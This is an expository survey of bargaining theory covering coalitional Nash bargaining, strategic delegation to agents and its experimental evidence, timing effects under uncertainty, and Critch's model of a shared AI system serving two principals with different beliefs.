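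The expansion axiom concerns a choice between two deals that no coalition blocks. If a rule allows one of them, there must be some way to scale up the parties' payoffs, by the same factors in both deals and with the threats unchanged, so that the rule still allows it. Vohra and Ray show that this excludes a rule that subtracts an average of the coalitions' threats from the payoffs and compares the products. Suppose three parties choose between deals worth (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4), and the rule subtracts 1 from each of the first two parties' payoffs. The products tie, at 2·2·1 and 1·1·4, so the rule allows either deal. If we double every payoff, the products become 5·5·2 = 50 and 3·3·8 = 72, and the rule allows only the second deal. The same happens with any other factors above 1.

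Vohra and Ray consider the axiom natural and weak, but it is harder to defend by appeal to everyday bargaining than Nash's axioms are. Someone who rejects it needs another reason to treat threats as limits, and models of how the parties bargain provide one.

### Who makes the next offer

In Compte and Jehiel's model, only one team may form, and the full group would earn the most. Each period, a randomly chosen party proposes a team and a division of its earnings. Everyone discounts later payoffs. Compte and Jehiel show that, as the parties become more patient, any efficient stationary equilibrium must give them the coalitional Nash payoffs. In a stationary equilibrium, the parties' moves do not depend on past offers. But an equilibrium that is both efficient and stationary exists only under conditions stricter than a non-empty core.

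Suppose that each round of delay costs our three firms 1 per cent. If everyone always proposed the full group, each firm would expect $40. Firm 1 would then do better to propose to firm 2 alone, because it would have to pay firm 2 only $39.60 of the $100 they would share. This fits a result in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero, 2021) that if the full group always forms without delay under random proposals, the expected payoffs must lie in the core.

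So in equilibrium the proposers sometimes leave firm 3 out, and this risk lowers the offer that firm 3 will accept. The price settles at $20, exactly what firm 3 adds to the total. Firm 2's price settles at $40 for the same reason. Firm 1 belongs to every team that anyone proposes. It keeps $60 when it makes the offer, which happens a third of the time, and otherwise gets 99 per cent of what it expects from waiting:

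v₁ = ⅓ · 60 + ⅔ · 0.99 · v₁

This gives firm 1 an expected payoff of $58.82, firm 2 $40.40 and firm 3 $20.20. The final team excludes firm 3 about 2 per cent of the time and firm 2 about 0.5 per cent of the time. As the cost of delay goes to zero, these risks also go to zero and the payoffs converge on $60, $40 and $20.

Nieva (2015), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution with Simultaneous Payoff Demands*, reaches the same solution without alternating offers. A randomly picked party chooses a coalition, and all the coalition's members then state their demands at the same time, as in Nash's demand game. The result covers an employer and any number of identical workers. For example, if an employer can earn $100 with either of two workers and $120 with both, the coalitional Nash solution gives the employer $80 and each worker $20. The solution would be an equal split only if that split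 were in the core.

A small change in the procedure can undo the result. In Ray's model, whoever refuses an offer makes the next one, which makes refusing more valuable, and a coalition that has formed can't admit anyone later. If our three firms are very patient, firms 1 and 2 can each count on about $50 from a deal with each other. Firm 3 won't accept less than about $30, because it could refuse and then offer firm 1 $50 of the $80 that the two of them can earn together. If firm 1 proposed the full group, it would have to pay $50 to firm 2 and $30 to firm 3, and would keep only $40. It therefore forms a coalition with firm 2 alone, and firm 3 gets nothing. The total is $20 less than the full group would earn, even though the core is non-empty.

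Ray proves that if patient parties reach an efficient outcome in this model, it lies in the core. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, show that the full group can form at once, whoever proposes first, only if no smaller coalition earns more per head. Our firms don't meet this condition, because the full group earns $40 per head and firms 1 and 2 alone earn $50. If the parties can renegotiate, some of the waste may disappear, since firms 1 and 2 could still admit firm 3 and share the extra $20.

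### Which threats are credible

The core allows a departing coalition to divide its earnings in any way. Vohra and Ray also consider the case where the coalition must bargain over its earnings by the same Nash rule. Firms 1 and 2 would then split their $100 equally, so they can threaten to leave only if each would get less than $50 by staying.

This can make a deal possible even when the core is empty. In the $70 version, the three pairs would split their earnings 50–50, 40–40 and 35–35. If the full group divides its earnings $50, $35 and $35, no pair will leave, because firm 1 can't do better with either partner and firms 2 and 3 would gain nothing by leaving together. Of all the divisions that no pair would leave, this one has the largest product. Vohra and Ray prove that when money is transferable and the full group earns at least as much as any set of separate coalitions, an efficient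 solution of this kind exists even if the core is empty.

In the original example their solution is also $50, $35 and $35, but this is outside the core. Firms 1 and 2 together get $85 but could earn $100 by leaving, so both would gain if they could first agree to split the $100 into, say, $57 and $43. Whether the core is the right standard therefore depends partly on the agents' authority. Compte and Jehiel's solution is safer if the agents can sign an unequal side deal before they leave, but the weaker test may be enough if they would have to start bargaining afresh afterwards.

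A single number v(S) can't describe a coalition's earnings when they depend on what those outside it do. In Vohra and Ray's example, three countries can each pay to reduce pollution, which benefits all three. If the countries are identical and all cooperate, each gets 3.46. If one leaves and the other two continue to cooperate, the leaver gets 3.50 and the other two get about 2.89 each. Full cooperation produces a total of 10.39, which is too little to give every country the 3.50 it could get by leaving. In Vohra and Ray's model, two countries cooperate and one stays out, even though all three could sign a binding agreement and nobody has any private information. If the leaver expected the other two to stop cooperating as well, leaving would be worth only 2.67, and all three would stay.

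## Why would a principal give her agent a goal other than her own?

In the last two sections' examples, each agent wanted what its principal wanted. But a principal can sometimes get more by choosing an agent who wants something else. A seller who would take any price above zero can't convincingly threaten to refuse $60. If she sends an agent who would lose money on any sale below $70, the agent's threat to refuse is convincing, because refusing is in the agent's own interest.

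Economists trace this idea to Thomas Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, describe the mechanism in general terms. The other players plan around how you would respond to their moves. If you hand your decisions to an agent and set his incentives, you change those responses, and the others change their plans. The mechanism needn't involve money. For example, a government whose constitution requires a large majority to ratify a treaty can truthfully tell its negotiating partners that a weak deal won't pass.

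### Paying an agent for failure

*Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining* (Kirstein, 2009) works out how a principal could do this with a contract. Suppose a buyer values a good at 1 and the seller has no other use for it. Both are risk-neutral, so if they bargain for themselves, the Nash solution sets the price at ½. Now suppose the seller sends an agent. She can't give him binding orders such as a minimum price, but she can promise him a share s of the price p if there is a deal and a bonus F if there is none.

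The agent's gain from a deal is sp − F, and the buyer's gain is 1 − p. The Nash solution therefore maximises

(sp − F)(1 − p)

The derivative with respect to p is s(1 − p) − (sp − F), which is zero when

p = (1 + F/s)/2

If the agent receives a share s of the price for a deal and a fee F for failure, the Nash solution sets the price midway between F/s and the buyer's valuation. At a price of F/s, the agent earns as much from a deal as from failure, so he won't accept less, even if the seller would. Suppose the buyer values the good at $100 and the contract offers the agent 10 per cent of the price or $4 for failure. The agent's minimum is then $40 and the price is $70. The agent earns $7 and the seller, who never has to pay the $4, keeps $63, compared with $50 if she had bargained for herself.

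When there is a bonus, a smaller share raises the floor, because the agent needs a higher price to make up for the bonus he gives up. The share doesn't affect the price if there is no bonus, since it then only rescales the agent's utility.

The seller can't push this as far as she likes:

- F can't be more than s, or the agent would earn more from failure than from any price the buyer would accept.
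- The agent must earn at least u, the amount he could earn elsewhere.
- The seller must end up with more than she could get by bargaining for herself.

The seller's best contract sets both s and F equal to u. If the agent could earn $5 elsewhere, she offers him 5 per cent of the price if he makes a deal and $5 if he doesn't. The floor and the price are then both $100. The agent gets $5, the seller keeps $95 and the buyer gains nothing. The seller gains from hiring the agent as long as he could earn less than $50 elsewhere.

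Kirstein (2024), in *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, again finds a single best contract, which gives the agent a small share and a high reward for failure and does not depend on the agent's bargaining skill. The reward is high only relative to the share. In the example it is $5, which is also the most the agent could earn from a sale.

Contract theory usually gives the opposite advice. A principal who can't observe how hard a risk-neutral agent works should let him keep everything he earns and charge him a fixed fee. Kirstein's model doesn't need this incentive because the agent doesn't have to make any effort. Kirstein suggests that his result may help to explain why estate agents typically get a commission of only 6 per cent. At that rate, an agent who raises the price of a house from $420,000 to $430,000 earns $600 more. But these agents get nothing if the house doesn't sell,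 and by Kirstein's formula a small share without a bonus doesn't raise the price.

The best contract also prevents a sale if the principal overestimates the buyer's value even slightly. At a price of $100, both the agent and the buyer are indifferent between a deal and no deal. If the buyer values the good at only $95, the agent can earn at most $4.75 by selling it, so he lets the talks fail and collects his $5.

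### When both sides do it

Kirstein leaves open what happens if the buyer hires an agent too, but the same calculation covers this case. Suppose the buyer's agent earns a share t of the buyer's saving, 1 − p, and a bonus G if there is no deal. He then refuses any price above an invented ceiling of 1 − G/t. If the floor is no higher than the ceiling, the Nash solution is the midpoint between them. Otherwise the agents make no deal.

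With a good worth $100 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, the prices are:

| Seller's invented floor | Buyer's ceiling $100 (true) | Buyer's ceiling $60 | Buyer's ceiling $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (true) | $50 | $30 | $10 |
| $40 | $70 | $50 | no deal |
| $80 | $90 | no deal | no deal |

If both exaggerate moderately, they agree on $50, the same price as without agents, but they also have two agents to pay. This isn't stable either, because if the buyer sets a ceiling of $60, the seller would do best to set a floor of exactly $60, which would also be the price.

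If each principal offers the contract that would be best against an opponent without an agent, the seller's floor is $100 and the buyer's ceiling is zero. The agents can't agree on a price, and each principal pays her agent $5 for failing. If only the seller backed down, she would save the $5 but have to give the good away.

There are also many equilibria in which they do agree. Any price can be the outcome of one if the seller's floor and the buyer's ceiling both equal that price. The principals are in effect playing Nash's demand game, with contracts in place of demands, and they have the same problem of settling on one price. If one of them can sign first and show her contract to the other, she can take nearly all the gains from the trade, because the other's best response is to accept what is left.

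### Choosing a goal and choosing a report

An invented floor leads to the same price as a false bid of the same amount, as with the $940 floor in the holiday sale. This holds for any goal that the other side can see.

Let R(v₁, v₂) be the agreement that the Nash solution selects when the two utility functions are v₁ and v₂, and let u₁ and u₂ be the principals' true utilities. If each principal gives her agent a goal vᵢ and the agents bargain sincerely, principal i ends up with

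uᵢ(R(v₁, v₂))

If each principal reports a function vᵢ to an arbiter who applies the Nash solution, instead of giving that function to an agent, she gets the same outcome. If the principals also have the same functions to choose from, the two games have the same strategies and payoffs, and therefore the same equilibria.

For example, the risk-averse B, who got $33.33 when sharing $100 with the risk-neutral A, could get $50 by telling the arbiter that every extra dollar is worth the same to B. B could also get $50 by being honest and sending a risk-neutral agent. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, therefore lists studies of misreporting among the forerunners of his own work on delegation, including a 1979 result by Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian that each side does best to claim to be risk-neutral. By the same reasoning, each side should hire a risk-neutral agent.

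The equivalence ignores what the agent costs and assumes that the principal can't change the agent's goal once the talks have begun. But it means that honesty from agents wouldn't be enough to make the Nash solution safe from manipulation. Suppose an arbiter could tell for certain whether an agent was reporting his goal truthfully. A seller who would accept less than $80 could still appoint an agent who honestly refuses anything below that price, and the arbiter's confirmation would make the agent's position more credible.

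### Two nations and a public good

Segendorff studies principals who choose an agent for his opinions and pay him a flat wage, much as voters choose a president. Each of two nations has one unit of resources to divide between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as lower carbon emissions. Citizens differ in a taste parameter θ between 0 and 1, and a citizen with taste θ would ideally spend 1 − θ on the public good. Segendorff's figures fit the utility function

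θ · ln(1 − own nation's provision) + total provision

In each nation, one citizen is the principal, and she may send any citizen to the talks, including herself. The agents then reach the Nash solution for their own utilities. Segendorff compares two levels of authority. If the talks fail, an agent with high authority decides how much of the public good his nation will provide, while an agent with low authority leaves that decision to his principal.

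When both principals have a taste of 0.2, the results are:

| Arrangement | Taste of each agent | Public good from each nation | Each principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals bargain for themselves | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.3395 |
| Agents with low authority | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.3268 |
| No bargaining | none | 0.80 | 1.2781 |
| Agents with high authority | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.2227 |

Under both kinds of delegation, the principals choose agents who care less about the public good than they do. With low authority, the damage is small. A principal can always represent herself and get more than she would without bargaining, so in equilibrium she does at least that well. But at least one principal is worse off than if both had represented themselves.

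High authority adds a threat. If nation 1 sends an agent with a taste of 0.5 and the talks fail, he will provide only 0.5 of the public good, whereas his principal would have provided 0.8. This lowers the other nation's disagreement utility by 0.3. If nation 2's principal bargains for herself, nation 1 then provides 0.69 and nation 2 provides 0.92, which gives their principals utilities of about 1.38 and 1.10. Unlike the threat of a costly lawsuit, this threat is credible without a binding commitment, because nation 1's agent would choose 0.5 anyway.

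Nation 2's principal has the same incentive, and Segendorff compares the result to a prisoners' dilemma. When both send agents with a taste of 0.5, each nation provides less than it would have without talks, and both principals are worse off. The order of the four arrangements stays the same when one principal has a taste of 0.3 and the other 0.2.

Both principals would prefer to limit their agents' authority. In *Delegation of Bargaining and Power* (1998), Segendorff lets each principal choose both her agent's taste and his authority, and finds that in equilibrium they give their agents full power. This harms at least one of them and can leave both worse off than if they had not bargained. He acknowledges that his results depend on the utility function he chose. He also reports a 1989 model by Stephen Jones in which two principals divide private goods and get nothing while they disagree.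 In that model too, delegation can never leave both better off than if they had represented themselves.

### Contracts that also have to motivate

Real agents have to work, and they often know more than their principals. Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, study a seller who hires a delegate without knowing how much the buyer will pay, how hard the delegate will work or how much he minds the effort. The delegate learns the buyer's valuation when they meet, but the seller sees only the money the delegate brings back. The contract is public and cannot be changed.

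If the seller knew the buyer's valuation, she could pay the delegate only if he sold at exactly that price. Since she doesn't know it, Cai and Cont have her set a minimum price and pay a commission on whatever the delegate gets above it. If the contract had no effect on the buyer, a commission on the whole price would be best. The minimum price strengthens the delegate's position, because he earns nothing from a sale below it. This minimum has the same effect as Kirstein's F/s.

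A simplified example without effort shows what the seller gains and what she risks. Suppose that the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the good costs the seller nothing, and the delegate and the buyer have equal bargaining power. Without a minimum, the average price is $25. With a minimum of m dollars, the price is the midpoint between m and the buyer's valuation, or there is no sale if the valuation is below m. Before commission, the seller's average revenue is

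25 + m/2 − 3m²/400

This is largest, at $33.33, when m is also $33.33. One buyer in three now leaves without the good. Since these are the buyers who value it least, the failed bargains lose only about 11 per cent of the possible gains from trade.

Cai and Cont's full model gives similar results. In one numerical example, 39 per cent of deals fail because of the minimum price, and this destroys 16 per cent of total surplus. The seller still expects over 65 per cent more than if she had ignored the strategic value of the contract. The deals fail even though the delegate and the buyer have no secrets from each other. The seller had to choose the delegate's incentives before anyone knew who the buyer would be.

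How the minimum price affects the delegate's effort depends on what kind of effort it is:

- Some effort makes him a better bargainer, such as research on the customers. A higher minimum price then goes with a lower commission and less effort. The seller gives the more able delegates a lower minimum and a higher commission, so they have more freedom and more at stake.
- Other effort makes it more likely that he finds a buyer at all, such as advertising. The minimum price and the commission can then move together or in opposite directions, depending on what has changed.

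Cai and Cont think that American car dealers use contracts of this kind. Most salespeople earn 25 to 30 per cent of the gross profit on a car, but dealers calculate that profit from the manufacturer's invoice price. The car costs the dealer less than that, because the manufacturer later pays back 2 to 3 per cent of the invoice and often adds other rebates. A salesperson therefore has no reason to sell below the invoice price, even when the dealer would still make money.

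### What if the other side can't see the contract?

All these results assume that the other side knows the agent's incentives. But most contracts between principals and agents are private, so a seller can easily claim to have promised her agent a bonus for failure when she hasn't.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, describe a result that Michael Katz published in 1991. If outsiders can't see the contracts, a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegation as without it. A buyer who can't see a seller's contract with her agent can't react to it, so the seller should take the buyer's behaviour as given. Her best contract then makes the agent respond to the buyer as she would herself.

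Katz's result seems to leave little of the theory, but Koçkesen and Ok point out two gaps in the argument. First, the other side may see that you have sent an agent, even if the contract is secret. Second, a game can have Nash equilibria that rest on threats nobody would believe, and Katz's result doesn't rule out that a secret contract could make such a threat believable.

They illustrate this with an ultimatum game, in which one player makes a single offer and the other can only accept or refuse. The proposer can make a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives him $1 and the responder $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. She would like to threaten to refuse the low offer, but once he has made it, she would rather have $1 than nothing. The proposer therefore makes the low offer, and she accepts.

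Now let the responder hire an agent, at a total cost of less than $4. A tough contract pays the agent only if he refuses a low offer or accepts a high one. A weak contract pays the agent for accepting either offer. If the proposer can see that the contract is tough, he makes the high offer. If he can see only that there is an agent, he has to guess which contract the agent has. The high offer brings the proposer $1 for certain, and the low offer brings him $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. He should therefore make the high offer if he thinks the chance of a tough contract is at least four in five.

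This gives the game two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires nobody, because she expects the proposer to assume that any agent has a weak contract. In the other, she hires an agent, usually or always with the tough contract, and gets the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok find the first kind implausible. A responder would not pay an agent just to accept the dollar she could have accepted herself, so a proposer who meets an agent should conclude that the agent has the tough contract.

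They prove a general version of this for games in which the players move in turn and only one side can hire an agent. Suppose the original game has a Nash equilibrium that is better for the principal than the usual outcome, and in which the other side always responds sensibly. The principal will then hire an agent and benefit, provided that hiring is cheap enough and the other side draws reasonable conclusions from seeing the agent. In 1997, Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai had also studied ultimatum games and shown that unobserved delegation can change the outcome under some conditions.

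A responder may even gain by leaving the proposer uncertain. *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision* analyses ultimatum bargaining over a public good when the parties can hide how their agents decide. The responder benefits from this opacity even when both sides use agents, and the uncertainty does not cause inefficient breakdowns in bargaining.

A contract is also a weaker commitment if the principal can rewrite it. Once the proposer has made the low offer, the responder and her tough agent would both prefer to cancel their contract. She could pay the agent a few cents more than his fee to accept, and keep most of the dollar. If the proposer expects this, he makes the low offer. Cai and Cont read the research as showing that secrecy and renegotiation limit the power of such contracts without eliminating it. A seller who deals with many customers, for instance, may stick to her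 contracts to protect her reputation.

### Can visible contracts help both sides?

When both principals can show each other their contracts, they may also use the contracts to cooperate. Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Kalai showed in 1991 that suitable contracts can bring about any Pareto efficient outcome of the original game. According to Cai and Cont, this requires that every principal can hire an agent, that the contracts are observable and final, and that the agents do exactly what their contracts reward.

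These contracts set targets. For example, the seller could pay her agent only if the price is at least $50, and the buyer could pay his only if it is at most $50. Both agents then earn something only at a price of exactly $50. If the seller raised her target to $60, there would be no deal, so she has no reason to change it. Segendorff's two principals could do something similar if they paid their agents only for an agreement in which each nation provides 0.90. In his model they can't, because the agents get a flat wage and the principals can choose only their agents' tastes.

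But the result covers every efficient outcome. Targets of $90 on both sides are as stable as targets of $50, and if the seller's target is $90 and the buyer's is $50, there is no deal. The principals would still have to agree on a price before they wrote the contracts, which is the problem they hired the agents to solve. Safe Pareto improvements, changes to the agents' instructions that leave no principal worse off, are an attempt to avoid this difficulty.

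### Experiments with human delegates

Laboratory experiments confirm that delegates change the outcome, but often not for the reasons in the theory. People who bargain face to face in the laboratory nearly always reach efficient agreements, while bargaining outside it often seems to break down. When Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, had people bargain through agents instead, inefficiency rose substantially. They take this as an explanation of the difference, since most real negotiators are agents. The result fits the deadlock that two-sided delegation can produce, but it doesn't show that the principals were trying to commit themselves.

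Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, used an ultimatum game in which either the proposer or the responder could have a delegate. In theory, a delegate can't help the proposer, because a responder who cares only about money would accept almost any offer, so the proposer has no use for a commitment. But proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, whether delegation was required or optional. Something other than commitment must explain this. One possibility is that responders are less willing to punish an unfair offer when it comes from a delegate.

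For responders, the results go against Koçkesen and Ok's argument. When a responder used a delegate under what Fershtman and Gneezy call unobserved delegation, her share fell, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Koçkesen and Ok would have expected proposers to think the delegate less willing. But the responder in their model cares only about money, while real people often refuse insulting offers, so a real responder may already be tougher than her delegate.

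The proposer's advantage isn't universal either. In an experiment reported in *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), proposers who had to use an agent hired from a competitive market made significantly higher offers than those who decided for themselves. Choy and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the responder's power to reject an offer and on how the principals pay their agents.

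*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) tested whether principals choose the contracts that theory recommends, but in a market rather than a negotiation. Two firms competed by choosing how much to produce, and each owner could pay her manager either for profit alone or for profit plus a bonus on sales. In theory, the bonus leads a manager to produce more and the rival firm to produce less, so both owners should choose it. Few owners did. The others had good reason not to, because when only one manager had the bonus, the managers didn't behave as the theory predicts, and an owner who offered it couldn't count on the rival firm to cut production.

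## What if the principals' utilities are uncertain or change after the deal?

The principals in the last section gave their agents different goals to gain an advantage, but the utilities in a bargaining problem can also be wrong when nobody is being strategic. Peitler points out in *Rational Bargaining* (2023) that a firm and a union negotiating wages don't know what inflation will be. Negotiators in this position can settle now or wait until they know more, and under the Nash solution this choice can change what each side gets.

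### Settling before or after the news

Suppose two research groups, A and B, share ten hours on a computer, and neither can use it unless they agree. An hour is always worth 1 to B. It is worth 4 to A if A's new data arrive in time and 1 if they don't, and both cases are equally likely. If x is A's utility and y is B's, the possible deals lie on the line x + y = 10 without the data and on x + 4y = 40 with them.

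| Utilities of A and B | Without the data | With the data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| They bargain afterwards | 5 and 5 | 20 and 5 | 12.5 and 5 |
| They bargain beforehand | 0 and 10 | 40 and 0 | 20 and 5 |

If the groups wait to see whether the data arrive, the Nash solution gives each of them five hours in both cases, because multiplying A's utility by four doesn't change the agreement. If they bargain beforehand, they can agree on a plan that divides the hours differently in each case, and the feasible set consists of the average utilities from all such plans. The Nash solution then gives A all ten hours if the data arrive and B all ten if they don't, which raises the product of the average gains from 62.5 to 100.

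The gain comes from trading hours between the two cases. A gives up five hours when an hour is worth 1 to A and gets five more when an hour is worth 4. B gives and receives the same number of hours and expects 5 with or without the trade. The groups can make this trade only before they know which case they are in.

That is also when one of them will want to reopen the deal. If the data don't arrive, A gets nothing under the plan but would get five hours if talks restarted. If the data do arrive, B gets nothing under the plan and would gain from new talks. The disappointed group gets only its disagreement payoff, so it loses nothing by walking out. If both groups expect this, the plan is worthless and they are back to 12.5 and 5.

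Peitler describes a similar problem with an arbitrator who must give a single item to one of two people. Under the Nash solution, she should toss a coin, even though giving the item directly to either person would not be a Nash solution. Peitler considers this irrational because a lottery can't be better than all of its prizes. The result is also hard to enforce, since the loser can cite the same rule after the toss and ask for another.

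### Rules that don't depend on timing

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asked which rules avoid this conflict. A rule is linear if settling beforehand gives the parties exactly the average of what they would get by waiting. Myerson proved that an efficient linear rule must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of utilities. In the computer example, an arbiter might count each unit of A's utility as half a unit of B's. By that measure, an hour is worth more to B if the data don't arrive and more to A if they do. She would therefore choose the same plan before and after the news, and the losing group couldn't cite her rule to demand a different one.

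Myerson's weaker condition, concavity, requires only that everyone expects at least as much from settling beforehand as from waiting. Together with efficiency and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, it allows egalitarian rules as well as utilitarian ones. If the groups wait, equal gains would be 5 each without the data and 8 each with them, an average of 6.5, whereas an egalitarian deal made beforehand gives each group 8.

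The Nash solution can fail even the weaker test. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, the groups can divide ten units of utility as they like, and in the other, the only possible deal is worth 8 to A and 2 to B. If they wait to learn which case holds, A expects 6.5 and B expects 3.5. If they settle before knowing, the Nash solution gives each an expected 5, because B can take more in the first case to make up for the second. A will therefore insist on waiting, and B on settling now.

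A drawback of utilitarian rules is that somebody has to choose the weights. Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, defends a version that takes the weights from the problem. It scales each party's utility to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at that party's best outcome, then adds the two. Baris derives this rule from Nash's axioms by replacing the independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weak form of linearity. In the computer example, the best averages are 25 for A and 10 for B, so the plan scores 20/25 + 5/10 = 1.3, while five hours each in both cases scores 1. The arbiter must fix the scales before the news, because if she rescales afterwards, every efficient division scores 1 and the rule can't rank them.

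The timing of the deal matters less when the parties are unsure only about what they would get without one. Suppose two risk-neutral parties share $100, A's disagreement payoff is equally likely to be $0 or $40, and B's is $0. The Nash solution gives A $50 or $70 if they bargain after learning A's disagreement payoff, and $60 if they bargain before, so A's expected payoff is $60 either way. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) derives a family of solutions, including the Nash and egalitarian solutions, from conditions about such cases.

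### When the principals disagree about the odds

So far, A and B agree on how likely the data are to arrive. John Harsanyi's theorems supporting weighted sums also assume that people agree on probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) report that these theorems do not extend well to the framework economists now treat as standard, in which people may assign different probabilities to the same event.

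In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studies two principals who share one machine instead of each having their own agent, such as two nations with a joint AI system or a couple with a domestic robot. In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and 10 per cent sure that it will look green. Bob believes the reverse, and each knows the other's beliefs.

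Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 · 30 = 27 by their own beliefs. No fixed weights can produce this policy. Whatever the cake's color, the robot gives it to Alice if her weight is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if her weight is below one third, and cuts it in half if her weight is in between.

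Critch's theorem gives the general form of an efficient policy. For some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the machine must at every step choose the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂]

Here o is everything the machine has observed so far, and P₁(o) is the probability that principal 1's beliefs gave to those observations, given what the machine did. E₁[U₁] is the utility that she now expects, again by her own beliefs. So the ratio of the weights changes with each new observation:

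new w₁ / new w₂ = (w₁ / w₂) · (P₁ / P₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two principals gave to that observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become 90 and 10 per cent, and the robot gives her the cake.

The shift can also be gradual. Suppose one principal thinks a sensor will read "high" on 80 per cent of days and the other thinks 50 per cent. If their weights start out equal, three high readings in a row raise the first principal's weight to about 80 per cent, and a low reading on the fourth day lowers it to 62 per cent.

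In the proof, the machine can pick between policies at random before it starts, so the pairs of expected utilities form a convex set. Any efficient policy must therefore maximise w₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · E₂[U₂] for some weights. Critch then treats this sum as the goal of a single decision-maker who believes a hidden coin has chosen between two worlds, one for each principal. In each world, that principal's beliefs are correct and only that principal's utility counts. As observations come in, the decision-maker revises the probability of each world by Bayes' rule, and those probabilities are the weights.

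The policy is in effect a bet between the two people, and they expect to gain from it only because they disagree. Whatever colour the cake looks, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing. If the true chance of red is a half, each gets 15 on average, less than the 20 each would get from sharing. Mongin and Pivato distinguish between respecting unanimous preferences before uncertainty is resolved and after. Critch's theorem relies on the first kind, so it is less compelling if you think a shared machine shouldn't help its owners bet against each other.

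His theorem also assumes that the principals have learned what they can from each other. If Alice knows that Bob has seen the sensor at work and she hasn't, she should revise her view before she bets. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights either. A machine that serves only Alice is also efficient, so the principals still have to bargain over those weights.

Critch warns that principals may misreport their beliefs, for instance to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions will affect them, and that they may overstate what they could get without a deal. He leaves the remedy to future work. In the cake example, Alice can gain by misreporting her beliefs. Suppose the starting weights stay equal and she claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake looks red, her weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83 per cent, and she still gets all of it. If it looks green, her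 weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36 per cent, so she gets half. She now expects 29 instead of 27 by her true beliefs, while Bob expects 18, less than he would get if they shared the cake.

### When the opportunities grow

Parties often settle what they can now and leave the rest for later. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied a condition under which this does no harm. Suppose the feasible set is S today and will grow to a larger set T. The parties could bargain over S first and then bargain over T, with their first deal as the new disagreement point. The step-by-step condition requires that they end up where they would have been if they had bargained over T at once:

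F(T, F(S, d)) = F(T, d)

where F is the bargaining rule and d the original disagreement point.

Suppose two business partners can at first reach any utilities up to x + y = 10, and a new market then lets them reach anything up to x + 4y = 40. If they bargain only once, after the market has opened, the Nash solution gives them 20 and 5. If they also bargain before it opens, they first agree on 5 and 5. The Nash solution then measures gains from that deal and gives them 12.5 and 6.875. The second partner will therefore press for an early interim agreement, and the first will try to delay it. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives the same figures in this example.

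The egalitarian solution gives each partner 5 in the first step and 3 more in the second, for a total of 8 each, the same as it gives in a single step. Since both steps add equal gains, the partners move along the same straight line and stop where it meets the edge of T. A rule that always gives one partner four times the other's gain, for example, works the same way. Kalai called such rules proportional and used the step-by-step condition to characterise them.

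The drawback is that every proportional rule, including the egalitarian solution, depends on comparing one partner's utility with the other's. Rachmilevitch (2012) notes in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions need utilities to measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Two firms that care only about profit can compare their gains in dollars, but two states that disagree about territory and security have no such unit.

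Weakening the condition doesn't remove the need to compare utilities between people. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* shows that only two solutions satisfy a weaker version together with several classical axioms, and both make such comparisons. One is the egalitarian solution, and the other is a utilitarian solution that leaves nobody worse off than at disagreement.

### What can a contract repair?

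In the computer example, a contract that A and B can change only by mutual consent protects the plan. If the data don't arrive, A would like some hours back, but they would have to come from B, so B will refuse. The plan fails only if one group can withdraw without the other's consent.

Even then, a moderate penalty helps. Suppose a group that walks out loses c units of its own utility. Each group will then accept up to c less than it would get from new talks, and the best plan gives A an average of 12.5 + 1.5c while B still expects 5. A expects 15.5 if the penalty is 2, and the groups can carry out the full plan if it is 5. Such penalties don't have to be in the contract. *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities*, which models a principal who deals with two agents in turn, notes that the parties generally have an incentive to reopen the first contract, but that time and legal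 costs often make this difficult.

For the business partners, the mutual-consent clause instead makes the first deal the starting point for the second, which is why the second partner got 6.875 rather than 5. If the interim deal expired when the new market opened, the Nash solution would give them 20 and 5 again. Partners who use the Nash solution should therefore decide at the outset whether early agreements will expire, although they would have to bargain over that too.

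A change in preferences may give only one side a reason to renegotiate. Suppose two risk-neutral people agree to split a future payment of $100 equally, and one of them then becomes risk-averse, with the square-root utility of the earlier example. New talks under the Nash solution would give that person only $33.33, so the other would like to reopen the deal. A clause requiring mutual consent keeps the split at $50 each. If the change instead makes the old deal wasteful, the clause still lets both sides agree to a better one. For example, if one group has agreed to take mornings and the other evenings, they can swap if both come to prefer it.

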